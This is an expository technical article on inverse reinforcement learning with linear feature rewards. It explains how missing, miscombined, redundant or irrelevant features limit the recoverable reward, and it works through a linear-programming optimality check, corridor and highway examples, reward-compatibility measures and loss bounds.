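# Inverse reinforcement learning when the features cannot express the true reward

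## What inverse reinforcement learning does with a feature function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts from the behaviour, usually a human expert's, and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two reasons for using IRL: to acquire a skill from someone who has it, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Engineers have since used it to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict taxi routes, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes.

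Most inverse reinforcement learning methods build the reward from a short list of features that a person has chosen. If the features are poorly chosen, no setting of the method's parameters reproduces the expert's true reward, but the method still returns a reward.

### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The starting state is drawn from a distribution D, and the reward function R gives each state a number R(s). In the highway simulator that Abbeel and Ng (2004) built for *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the state records where the car and its neighbours are.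 The car moves faster than all the others, and its five actions steer it into one of three lanes or off the road on either side.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Following π from a random start produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return of the policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards along the way,

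E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | π],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. An optimal policy π* is one whose return no other policy exceeds.

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces R in this model with demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from the expert, and looks for a reward that explains them. The true reward, R*, is the one the expert's behaviour serves, and the recovered reward is the one the algorithm returns. The two can differ even under ideal conditions, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

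An algorithm also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the expert's actions follow from the reward. Most algorithms use one of three, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Under exact optimality, the expert takes only the best actions. Under Boltzmann rationality, the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s,a)), where Q\*(s,a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, so mistakes that lose more return are less likely. Under maximum causal entropy, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the expert maximises the return plus a bonus for randomising between actions.

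### Why the reward has to be built from features

In principle, an algorithm could learn R as a table with one number per state. For one of Abbeel and Ng's test environments, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the table would have 16,384 entries, and a handful of demonstrations pass through few of the cells. Abbeel and Ng instead divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each region a single unknown number, which leaves 64 numbers to learn.

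A table's worse defect is that it has no entry for a state outside the environment it came from. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) make this point in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, where they note that fitting the reward state by state can match the demonstrations without producing a reward that transfers to other environments. Transfer is much of the reason for wanting a reward at all. A small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, as Arora and Doshi observe, while the reward still applies and a planner can compute a new policy from it.

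Both difficulties have the same remedy. A feature function φ maps each state to a list of k numbers, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The algorithm only has to find the k weights. These weights give a reward to any state whose features can be computed, even one that nobody has visited. The algorithm can only return reward functions in the span of the features, which is the set of all reward functions the weights can produce.

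Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is an old approach and still the usual one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call linear rewards standard and assume a known feature function. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume the same form for a robot arm and note that the features may be hand-made, learned from data, or written by a large language model. Whatever their source, the features determine which rewards are possible before any demonstrations are seen.

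With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the span is large enough that fully general rewards can be learned, as Abbeel and Ng remark. But this amounts to using a table of rewards again, and it has the same defects. A useful feature function has to leave some things out, and problems arise when it leaves out something the true reward depends on.

### The return as a weighted sum

Linearity has a consequence on which much of the field rests. Put w·φ(s) in place of R(s) in the definition of the return. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

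return of π = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … | π]
= w · E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π]
= w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) in the last line holds the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. It does not depend on the weights. Averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of it for the expert, without any knowledge of the reward.

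In Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, one demonstrated driving style, "nice", avoids collisions and prefers lanes further to the right. Two minutes of this driving gave five entries for road position, which add up to one: 0.1325 for the left lane, 0.2033 for the middle, 0.5983 for the right, 0.0658 for off-road right and zero for off-road left. The recovered weights, in the same order, were 0.0077, 0.0078, 0.0318, −0.0035 and −0.0439. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives road position's contribution to the demonstrator's return, 0.0214. The learned policy divides its time differently, with 0.0904 in the left lane and 0.2287 in the middle, but road position also contributes 0.0214 to its return, so the two ways of driving are worth the same under these weights.

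Two policies with identical feature expectations have the same return under every reward in the span of the features. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations μ therefore does as well as the expert on the true reward without identifying that reward, but this argument holds only if the true reward is in the span.

### How features can be poor

A feature function can be poor in several ways, with different consequences. Levine and colleagues used a highway where the other vehicles are either civilian or police. Their driver goes as fast as possible, but never exceeds twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. Their features include the distances to the nearest police vehicle and the nearest civilian vehicle.

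A feature would be missing if the list gave only the distance to the nearest vehicle of any kind. A state with a police car just ahead would then have the same φ as a state with a civilian car in the same place, so every choice of weights would give them the same reward, although speeding is bad in the first and fine in the second. The driver would seem to brake for some cars and not others for no reason, and a noisy behavioural model would treat this as error. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar medical example. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but nobody recorded the blood pressure. Ordinary IRL may then infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. This case is worse than the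 driving one. The police car is still part of the driving state, so a policy can react to it if some reward makes that worthwhile, but neither the reward nor the policy can depend on blood pressure when it is absent from the data.

Even with the police feature restored, the list can still fail, because the right quantities may enter in the wrong functional form. If one feature is 1 when the car is fast and another is 1 when police are near, going from slow to fast changes the reward by the weight on speed, whether or not police are near. The driver's preferences require that weight to be positive on the open road and negative beside a police car, but a single weight can't be both. Expressing the reward requires the product of the two features, which is 1 only when the car is fast and police are near. Choi and Kim start from this problem in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for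 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that people often find it hard to specify by hand features in which the true reward is linear.

The way a single quantity is encoded can cause the same problem. A weight on raw distance makes the reward rise or fall at a constant rate, so it cannot express a threshold at two car-lengths. Abbeel and Ng divide the distance to the closest car into ten intervals with one feature each, so their weights can represent any function of those ten intervals.

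Redundant features make individual weights ambiguous, though they take nothing out of the span. The highway car is always in exactly one of five positions, so the five position features add up to 1 in every state. Adding 0.05 to all five weights raises the reward of every state by 0.05 and doesn't change the ranking of policies. It also changes the "nice" driver's weight for off-road left from −0.0439 to +0.0061, so the sign of that weight means nothing by itself. Correlated features cause a milder version of this problem. If a driver slows down only when in the right lane, the demonstrations give little evidence of how much of the reward comes from the lane and how much from the speed.

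A method can also fail because it is given too many irrelevant features. In a comparison accompanying Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a "lawful" driver who avoids speeding in the right lane averages a speed of 2.41. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produced a policy averaging 1.05, the same as a random baseline, and mispredicted 38.6 per cent of the expert's actions against the baseline's 42.7. The linear form of the reward could also explain this result, since it cannot express a rule that ties speed to lane. But a rival method that builds its own combinations of features mispredicted 27.2 per cent, no better than the 27.0 of the purely linear method it was derived from, and Levine and colleagues attributed its failure to the irrelevant features.

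### The residual

Abbeel and Ng write a true reward that lies outside the span as

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + ε(s),

where w*·φ is the closest reward in the span and ε(s), the residual, is whatever remains. "Closest" needs a measure of distance; take it to mean that the largest error over all states is as small as possible. The police example is small enough to work out in full. Let the true reward be 1 for driving fast on the open road, −1 for driving fast near police, and 0 for driving slowly, and let the features be "fast", "police near" and a constant.

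| State | True reward | Closest reward in the span | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police near | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fast, no police near | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Slow, police near | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fast, police near | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The closest reward puts a weight of zero on speed. It is never wrong by more than half a point, but it is useless as a guide to how fast to drive, because the residual contains everything the driver cares about in that choice. The closest reward is used here to assess the features, and an algorithm that sees only behaviour need not return it. With the police feature missing, the same calculation gives a residual of size 1, because the true reward for driving fast near an unidentified car is either 1 or −1, and the best single number for both is 0. Redundant features by themselves leave no residual.

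With the residual in place, the return of a policy under the true reward has two parts:

w*·μ(π) + E[ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + … | π].

Matching the expert's feature expectations makes the first part equal for the learner and the expert. The second part can still differ between them, because it depends on which states the policy visits among those with the same feature values.

### What the recovered reward is for

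Whether this matters depends on how the result will be used. For example, a driver might avoid driving fast close behind police cars on a highway where police cars keep to the right lane and no other vehicle uses it. The feature list has no entry for police, but it has one for driving fast close behind a vehicle in the right lane. A negative weight on that entry reproduces the driver's behavior exactly.

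For copying the behaviour on that same highway, the learned reward works as well as the true one. Even a wrong reward is good enough for this use if it leaves the right policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng had this use in mind, and they state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, not on recovering the true reward.

If the police move to the middle lane, the same reward makes the car speed past them. Transfer, or planning in a new environment, needs a reward that is correct for the choices the agent faces there, which may never have come up in the old environment. Villin and colleagues therefore compute the best policy under the recovered reward for each set of transition probabilities and measure how far it falls short under the true reward. They judge the recovered reward by the worst case. Transfer is hard even with perfect features. Skalse and Abate show that, under the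 standard behavioural models, the ambiguity of the reward does no harm in the environment where the algorithm learned it, but robust transfer to other environments cannot be guaranteed. Poor features make transfer harder still. On the police highway with discretised features, Levine and colleagues found their nonlinear method only modestly better than the linear ones in the training environment, but far better on new stretches of road.

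The remaining use of the recovered reward is to learn what the expert wants, as a hospital might with its clinicians. In this example, the reward implies that the driver dislikes speeding in the right lane, which is false, and would be false even if the police never changed lanes. The learner may still perform well, so its behavior may never reveal the error to someone interpreting the weights.

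## Checking whether the features can still make the right behaviour optimal

On the police highway, a reward that penalises speeding in the right lane is false, yet it reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly. This is possible because a planner uses the reward only to compare policies, and many rewards rank the same policy first. Given the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, a linear program (a routine kind of optimisation problem) determines whether any choice of weights makes that policy optimal, without requiring knowledge of the true reward.

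### Optimality as a list of comparisons

The value V^π(s) is the return from starting in state s and following policy π. A policy π is optimal if there is no state in which the agent could increase its return by taking a different action once and then going back to π. Checking single departures is enough, because if none of them increases the return, no sequence of departures does either.

When the reward depends only on the state, the agent collects R(s) in state s whichever action it takes. R(s) therefore cancels when actions are compared, as Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert's action is optimal only if the expected value of the next state is at least as high after that action as after any alternative.

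Matrix notation collects all these comparisons in one line. Suppose there are N states.

- R is the column of N rewards, one per state.
- P_a is an N by N table for action a. Its row for state s holds the probabilities of the next state after taking a in s.
- P_π is the same table for the policy, so its row for s holds the probabilities after taking the expert's action in s.
- I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor.

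The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V^π = R + γP_πV^π. Solving for V^π gives V^π = (I − γP_π)^(−1) R. The inverse matrix has a concrete meaning: its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows π. Putting this expression for V^π into the comparison gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

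(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The inverse turns rewards into values, and the bracket on the left subtracts the expected next value under a from the expected next value under the expert's action. Each row of the result compares the expert's action with one alternative in one state.

The rewards that satisfy all the comparisons make up the feasible set. It is never empty, because R = 0 satisfies every comparison with equality, and it usually contains infinitely many other rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data.

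Checking that the features' span contains a reward in the feasible set is too weak a test, because every span contains the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. The test must also require the expert's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) note that the expert's policy is the only optimal one when every action the expert avoids is strictly worse. An exact planner must then return that policy.

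### The check as a linear program

To bring in the features, stack them into a table Φ with N rows and k columns, where row s is φ(s). A reward in the span is then R = Φw, and the condition becomes

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(−1) Φ w ≥ 0 for every action a.

Everything to the left of w is a table of known numbers. The product (I − γP_π)^(−1)Φ holds the expert's feature expectations from each starting state. Multiplying by (P_π − P_a) gives, for each state s and alternative action a, a list d(s,a) of k numbers, which are how much more of each feature the expert will accumulate, from the next step on, by taking its own action instead of a. The comparison requires w·d(s,a) to be positive.

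Each comparison is linear in the weights, so the whole check is a linear program with k + 1 unknowns, the weights and a margin t:

maximise t
subject to w·d(s,a) ≥ t for every state s and every alternative action a,
and −1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every weight.

The weights need bounds because doubling w doubles every margin, so without bounds t could grow without limit. The best t can't be negative, since w = 0 gives t = 0. If the best t is positive, the solver has found weights under which the expert's policy is uniquely optimal. If it is zero (in practice, zero up to rounding error), no such weights exist, and the features fail the check.

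Two actions with identical consequences in some state, such as standing still and walking into a wall, give a row of zeros for every feature function. That row forces t to zero whatever the features are, so the user has to remove it. Ties cause a similar false alarm. If two routes to a goal are equally short and the expert always takes the left one, even the true reward fails a strict check, because both routes are equally good under it. When there is independent reason to think the expert is indifferent, the user should remove the comparison between the two routes. If the demonstrations show the expert taking two different actions in the same state, exact optimality requires them to be equally good, so the inequality between them becomes an equation.

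The margin also indicates how accurate the planner has to be. Departing once from the expert's policy lowers the return by at least γt. A planner still picks the expert's action in every state if its estimate of each action's return is off by less than γt/2.

### A corridor where a wrong reward works

A corridor of five cells is small enough to check by hand. In each cell the agent can go left, go right or stay, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward, listed from the leftmost cell to the rightmost, is (0, 0, 0, 0, 10), so the expert goes right and then stays in the last cell. The two features are a constant and the cell number, so any reward built from them has to be a straight line along the corridor. It cannot match the true reward, which is flat for four cells and then jumps to 10.

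The table compares the true reward with a reward equal to the cell number (a weight of 1 on the cell number and 0 on the constant). The values are those of the expert's policy.

| Cell | True reward | Value under the true reward | Cell number as reward | Value under that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.61 | 1 | 40.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 72.90 | 2 | 44.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 81.00 | 3 | 47.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 90.00 | 4 | 49.00 |
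| 5 | 10 | 100.00 | 5 | 50.00 |

The expert's policy requires only that values rise from left to right, and both columns do, though they have little else in common. In each of the first four cells, going right leads to a more valuable cell than staying or going left, and in the last cell staying is better than going left. The smallest difference in value is 50 − 49 = 1, in the last two cells. With any other weight w on the cell number, every difference is multiplied by w, and the weight on the constant cancels out. So any positive weight on the cell number makes "go right and stay" uniquely optimal, and with weights of at most 1 the linear program returns t = 1.

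The behaviour matches exactly even though the reward matches poorly. The straight line closest to the true reward is (−3.75, −1.25, 1.25, 3.75, 6.25), which is wrong by 3.75 in three of the five cells.

### How much room the inequalities leave

For this corridor the whole feasible set fits in four lines. Write r₁ to r₅ for the rewards of the five cells. The expert's policy is uniquely optimal exactly when

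r₄ < r₅
r₃ < 0.1r₄ + 0.9r₅
r₂ < 0.1r₃ + 0.09r₄ + 0.81r₅
r₁ < 0.1r₂ + 0.09r₃ + 0.081r₄ + 0.729r₅.

The coefficients on each right-hand side add up to 1, so each line compares a cell's reward with a weighted average of the rewards in the cells ahead of it. The only requirement is that stopping in a cell must yield less reward than moving on. The rewards (−100, 3, −50, 5, 10) meet it, as the true rewards do.

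The inequalities leave the most freedom in states the expert never enters, as that odd reward shows. They limit how high the reward of such a state can be, but not how low. The expert never moves into the first cell from another cell, so its behaviour is optimal whether the reward there is −100 or 0. A cell that the expert crosses on the way to the prize does have a lower limit, because crossing it must still be worthwhile. With the other four rewards unchanged, the third cell's reward could fall to −55 but not to −56, where an agent in the second cell would do better to stay put. In a realistic problem, the expert never enters most of the states. A feature function can give all of those states badly wrong values without changing the observed behaviour, as long as the values are too low or the errors are smaller than the available slack.

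Two other changes to the reward preserve the order of policies in any environment of this kind. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number. Adding a constant c to every state's reward raises every return by c/(1 − γ), which is 10c in the corridor. Adding a constant preserves the order only because the process never stops. If an episode can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging it.

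The remaining freedom, potential shaping, is less obvious. Choose any function of the state, called a potential and written Φ(s) (with a state in brackets, unlike the feature table Φ), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions mostly cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Shaping shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In the corridor, let each cell's potential be its value under the true reward. The shaped reward for going right is then 0 in each of the first four cells; in the first, for example, it is 0.9 × 72.9 − 65.61 = 0. Staying in the first cell earns −6.561, and going left from the second earns −13.851. Staying in the last cell earns 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. Although the true reward depends only on the destination and the shaped reward evaluates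 every step, an agent that plans perfectly behaves the same under both, so watching it cannot reveal which one it has.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are, and that any other change to the reward may produce a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Replacing the true reward by the cell number in the corridor is neither scaling nor shaping, so its safety depends on such an assumption. It gives the wrong rewards for the other four cells, but this does no harm because the agent can always walk away from them. That may not be true if a planner reuses the reward in another environment.

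Together these freedoms account for the whole feasible set once the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use an explicit formula for it in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In discounted form, a reward is feasible exactly when it can be written as

R(s,a) = −A(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′, V is any function of the state, and A is zero for the actions the expert takes and anything from zero upwards for the others. The part containing V is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −V(s). The part containing A is a penalty on actions the expert avoids. Someone could pick V and A at random and get a reward that explains the expert perfectly.

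Features of the state alone can express only part of this set. A shaping term depends on the next state, so w·φ(s) usually cannot express a reward that includes one. Skalse and Abate observe that Ng and Russell's characterisation covers only rewards that depend on the state, and that allowing dependence on the next state reveals additional structure. Adding features of the action or the next state therefore enlarges the span in directions that can make the check pass, even when the true reward depends only on the state.

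### A corridor where no weights work

Now move the prize to the middle, so that the true reward is (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and keep the same two features. The expert walks to the third cell and stays there. Let w be the weight on the cell number. The constant cancels as before, so leave it out. Staying in the middle forever is worth 3w × 10 = 30w. The fourth cell is worth 4w + 0.9 × 30w = 31w under the expert's policy, because the expert would step back to the middle, and the second cell is worth 29w. For staying to be best, the middle must be worth at least as much as either neighbour:

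30w ≥ 31w and 30w ≥ 29w.

The first requires w ≤ 0 and the second w ≥ 0, so w = 0. The reward is then constant, and the expert's policy ties with every other policy. The linear program returns t = 0 and the check fails, because a linear reward cannot be highest only in the middle.

Whether a corridor passes the check depends on whether the residual reverses a comparison that determines the expert's choices, not on the residual's size. In the second corridor, which fails, the closest reward in the span is 5 everywhere, with an error of 5. The first corridor passes with an error of 3.75. Doubling its prize to 20 doubles the error to 7.5, and it still passes, even though its closest reward is now further from the true reward than the second corridor's.

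When no weights pass, some of the comparisons conflict. In the second corridor, the comparison with going right gives d = −1 for the cell number and the comparison with going left gives d = +1, so no weight makes both products positive. With more features, the conflict may involve more than two comparisons. By Gordan's theorem, whenever no weights pass, some combination of the lists d(s,a), with non-negative multipliers that are not all zero, sums to zero in every feature. Linear-programming solvers report these multipliers as "dual values". The comparisons with non-zero multipliers are the choices that the features cannot explain together, so they are the place to look for problems with the feature list.

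A missing feature shows up in the same way. Suppose the features do not distinguish police cars from civilian ones, and speeding up has the same effect on future features beside either. If the driver speeds up beside a civilian car but not beside a police car, the first choice gives a list d and the second gives −d. On the highway where police keep to the right lane and no one else uses it, the lane feature distinguishes the two situations, so the lists are no longer opposites and the check can pass.

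An IRL algorithm can return weights even when no weights make the expert's policy optimal. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), Ng and Russell's version for linear features allows for this case by replacing the hard constraints with a soft penalty. A user who wants to know whether the features suffice therefore has to test the comparisons separately.

### When the inputs are only roughly right

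The exact check requires knowing the expert's action in every state and the consequences of every action, including those the expert never took. Both are known in the corridors, but in practice we have to estimate them, and small errors in the estimates can reverse the result.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which changing the expert's action in one state rules out every nonzero reward. There are S states, and the agent makes one decision between two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, any positive weight explains the behaviour. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, that state requires the weight to be zero or less while the others require it to be zero or more, so only the zero reward remains. Even with a thousand states, one mistake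 by the expert or one recording error turns a pass into a failure. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that any method for learning the feasible set of linear rewards needs, in the worst case, at least as many observations of the expert as there are states, which is more than are available in a large problem.

Errors in the transition probabilities can be as damaging. Metelli and colleagues describe an expert choosing between two actions, each of which leads to one of two states. The chosen action leads to the first state with probability just above one half, and the other action gives even odds. If the estimate of that probability falls just below one half, the expert appears to prefer the wrong state, and the feasible set jumps by a fixed amount however small the error is. This happens when the reward may depend only on the state, as with features φ(s), or when it must make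 the expert's action better than the alternatives by a fixed margin. When the reward may depend freely on state, action and time, the feasible set moves smoothly with the estimates. A restricted reward has no spare parameters to compensate for a small error, so anyone who applies the check to estimated probabilities should rerun it with those probabilities slightly changed and distrust a result that flips.

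More data from the same expert may not help, because the recordings don't show what happens after an action no one took. Lazzati and colleagues construct a two-step example in which the expert always takes the first action, and the second might lead either to the same place or to a better one. A reward that explains the expert perfectly in the first case leaves the expert one point below the best possible total in the second, and the cases can't be distinguished even with unlimited recordings of this expert. They therefore calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data.

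### A graded version of the check

A yes-or-no test treats a feature function that fails because of one slip in a thousand states just like one that gets everything backwards. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with a number. Take a candidate reward r, compute the best return any policy could get under it, J\*(r), and subtract the return that the expert's policy gets under it, J^E(r):

C(r) = J\*(r) − J^E(r).

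The non-compatibility of r with the expert, C(r), is how suboptimal the expert would be if r were the true reward. Zero means that r is in the feasible set, and larger numbers mean that r explains the behaviour less well.

In their illustration, a person offered a muffin, a cake and a soup takes the muffin. Two candidate rewards both assign 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, but the first assigns 0.99 to the muffin and the second assigns 0. Neither is feasible, since the cake has the highest reward in both. But the first has a non-compatibility of 0.01 and the second has 1, which fits the intuition that the first is nearly right and the second is not. In the example with a slip in one of S equally likely states, a weight of 1 has a non-compatibility of 1/S, or 0.001 for a thousand states, so the features pass under any sensible tolerance.

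The graded version is also easier to estimate. For a reward in the span, J^E(r) is the weights times the expert's feature expectations, so estimating it doesn't require knowing what the expert would do in states it never visits. Lazzati and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features and the length of the task, not with the number of states. Computing the best return J\*(r) is an ordinary planning problem and still requires knowledge of the environment. Their framework also allows for an expert who is known to be imperfect. If the expert's shortfall should lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the non-compatibility is how far the calculated shortfall is outside that range.

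Non-compatibility is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed, because multiplying a reward by 0.01 also multiplies its non-compatibility by 0.01. The bad muffin reward, rewritten as 0, 0.01 and 0, scores 0.01 and looks as good as the nearly right one. A search for the weights with the lowest non-compatibility therefore shrinks them all to zero, which counts as a perfect fit. An upper bound on the rewards does not prevent this.

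Lazzati and colleagues also consider the ratio J^E(r)/J\*(r), which stays the same when the reward is scaled but changes when a constant is added to it. The nearly right muffin reward has a ratio of 0.99 and the bad one a ratio of 0. Adding 99 to each of the bad reward's three numbers raises its ratio to 0.99, so the two rewards are again level, although the bad reward still ranks the foods in the same order. Lazzati and colleagues prefer the difference, partly because most of the reinforcement learning literature measures suboptimality that way and partly because it is easier to analyse.

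A user can divide the expert's shortfall by the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy gets under the same reward. Finding the worst return takes one more planning run, with the signs of the weights reversed. The result runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if the reward is scaled or a constant is added to it. It is undefined for a constant reward, which rules out the degenerate solution. In the second corridor, with every agent starting in the first cell, the expert's shortfall is 45 per cent of the gap under a reward that rises with the cell number and 55 per cent under one that falls with it. The features allow only these two directions, and in both the expert looks about halfway between the best and worst possible agents. In the first corridor, the rising reward gives a shortfall of zero. The measure can mislead if some policy is disastrous under the candidate reward, because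 the gap becomes so wide that almost any expert looks close to the best.

A low non-compatibility score guarantees less than passing the strict check. Passing guarantees that planning with the recovered reward reproduces the expert's policy, whereas an agent that plans with the nearly right muffin reward eats the cake. If the reward instead gave the soup 1 and the cake 0, the non-compatibility would still be 0.01, but the agent would eat the soup. We can't tell from the person's choice of the muffin how much worse the cake or the soup would have been. To rule out a much worse choice, Lazzati and colleagues also require every policy that is nearly optimal under the reward to visit states and take actions with nearly the same frequencies as the expert.

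## Bounding the performance that can be lost

Features that fail the strict check may still be good enough if the learner loses only a little return by using them. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng stated that if the true reward is w\*·φ(s) + ε(s), their algorithm does worse than the expert by no more than O(‖ε‖∞), which means at most some constant times the largest absolute value of the residual ε(s) in any state. They call this a graceful degradation, because a small error in the features reduces return by a small amount. They leave out the constant, which can be large.

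### Deriving the bound

Take a policy π whose feature expectations equal the expert's, which is all that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires. The w\*·φ part of the return then cancels, and the loss comes entirely from the residual:

return of expert − return of π = E[Σ γᵗε(sₜ) | expert] − E[Σ γᵗε(sₜ) | π].

No term in either sum exceeds γᵗ‖ε‖∞ in size, and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case the expert spends all its time where the residual is +‖ε‖∞ and the learner spends all its time where it is −‖ε‖∞. Therefore

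loss ≤ 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) has the same term in the guarantee for its own algorithm. Syed and Schapire call the largest error of the best allowed weights the "representation error" of the features.

The constant is 20 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 200 for 0.99, but the range of possible returns grows in the same proportion. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is a fraction ‖ε‖∞ of that range for any discount factor.

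The bound is slightly tighter when the reward depends only on the state. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so the residual at the first step cancels and the bound becomes 2γ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

### The two corridors

The two corridors from the previous section show how loose the bound can be. With the prize of 10 in the last cell, ‖ε‖∞ is 3.75, so the bound is 2 × 3.75 × 10 = 75. An expert starting in the first cell earns 65.61, and no policy can earn less than zero, so no policy starting there can lose more than 65.61, which is already below the bound.

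The actual loss is zero. The expert heads right as fast as possible, and no other behaviour achieves as high a discounted total of cell numbers, so a learner with the same total must behave the same way. This holds for any features that pass the strict check. Under the weights that make the expert's policy uniquely optimal, a policy with the same feature expectations earns the same return, so it must agree with the expert in every state it visits.

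A near match also limits the loss in this corridor. Each departure from the expert's policy loses at most ten times as much true reward as cell-number reward. The ratio is highest for pausing one cell short of the prize, which loses 9 in true reward and 0.9 in cell-number reward. A learner whose discounted total of cell numbers is 0.5 below the expert's therefore loses at most 5 in true reward.

If the prize is instead in the third cell and the agent starts there, ‖ε‖∞ is 5 and the bound is 100. The expert stays put and earns 100, and its discounted total of cell numbers is 3 × 10 = 30.

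Consider a policy that flips a coin at the start, walks to the left end or the right end accordingly, and stays there. Its totals are:

- left: 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.9
- right: 3 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 50 = 47.1

The average is 30, so the policy matches the expert on the cell number, and every policy matches on the constant. But this policy collects the prize only at the first step, so it earns 10 instead of 100. No policy can earn less from this start, because the first 10 is guaranteed. The best and worst policies in this corridor therefore have identical feature expectations.

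The loss of 90 equals the tightened bound, 2 × 0.9 × 5 × 10, so no better constant holds in general. The two corridors have similar residuals, and their bounds differ by a third, but the learner loses nothing in one and can lose as much as any policy can in the other. The loss depends on whether the features constrain the learner to the expert's route, which ‖ε‖∞ does not measure.

Using the bound requires estimating the residual without knowing the true reward. One way is to find pairs of states with the same features and ask the expert how much better one is than the other. Half of the largest difference is a lower limit on ‖ε‖∞, and equals it if the features are fine-grained enough to give every distinct feature list its own reward. The bound is reassuring only if the residual is small. In a corridor with a prize of 10, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 out of 100 requires a residual of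 at most 0.25.

### What the guarantee requires of the learner

The derivation assumed that the two vectors of feature expectations match exactly. If they differ by a distance δ, the loss can grow by δ times the length of w\*, which Abbeel and Ng limit to at most 1. More demonstrations improve the estimate of the expert's feature expectations but don't change the residual term. Abbeel and Ng's result implies that halving the estimation error takes roughly four times as many demonstrations.

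The policy that matches is often a mixture, like the coin flip, which picks one of several policies at the start and then follows it. A user may prefer a single policy. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee by itself, because the policies can't all perform worse than their average. Finding it requires some knowledge of the true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer inspect the candidates, and there need be at most one more candidate than there are features. In the second corridor, a designer who inspected both candidates would see both move away from the prize.

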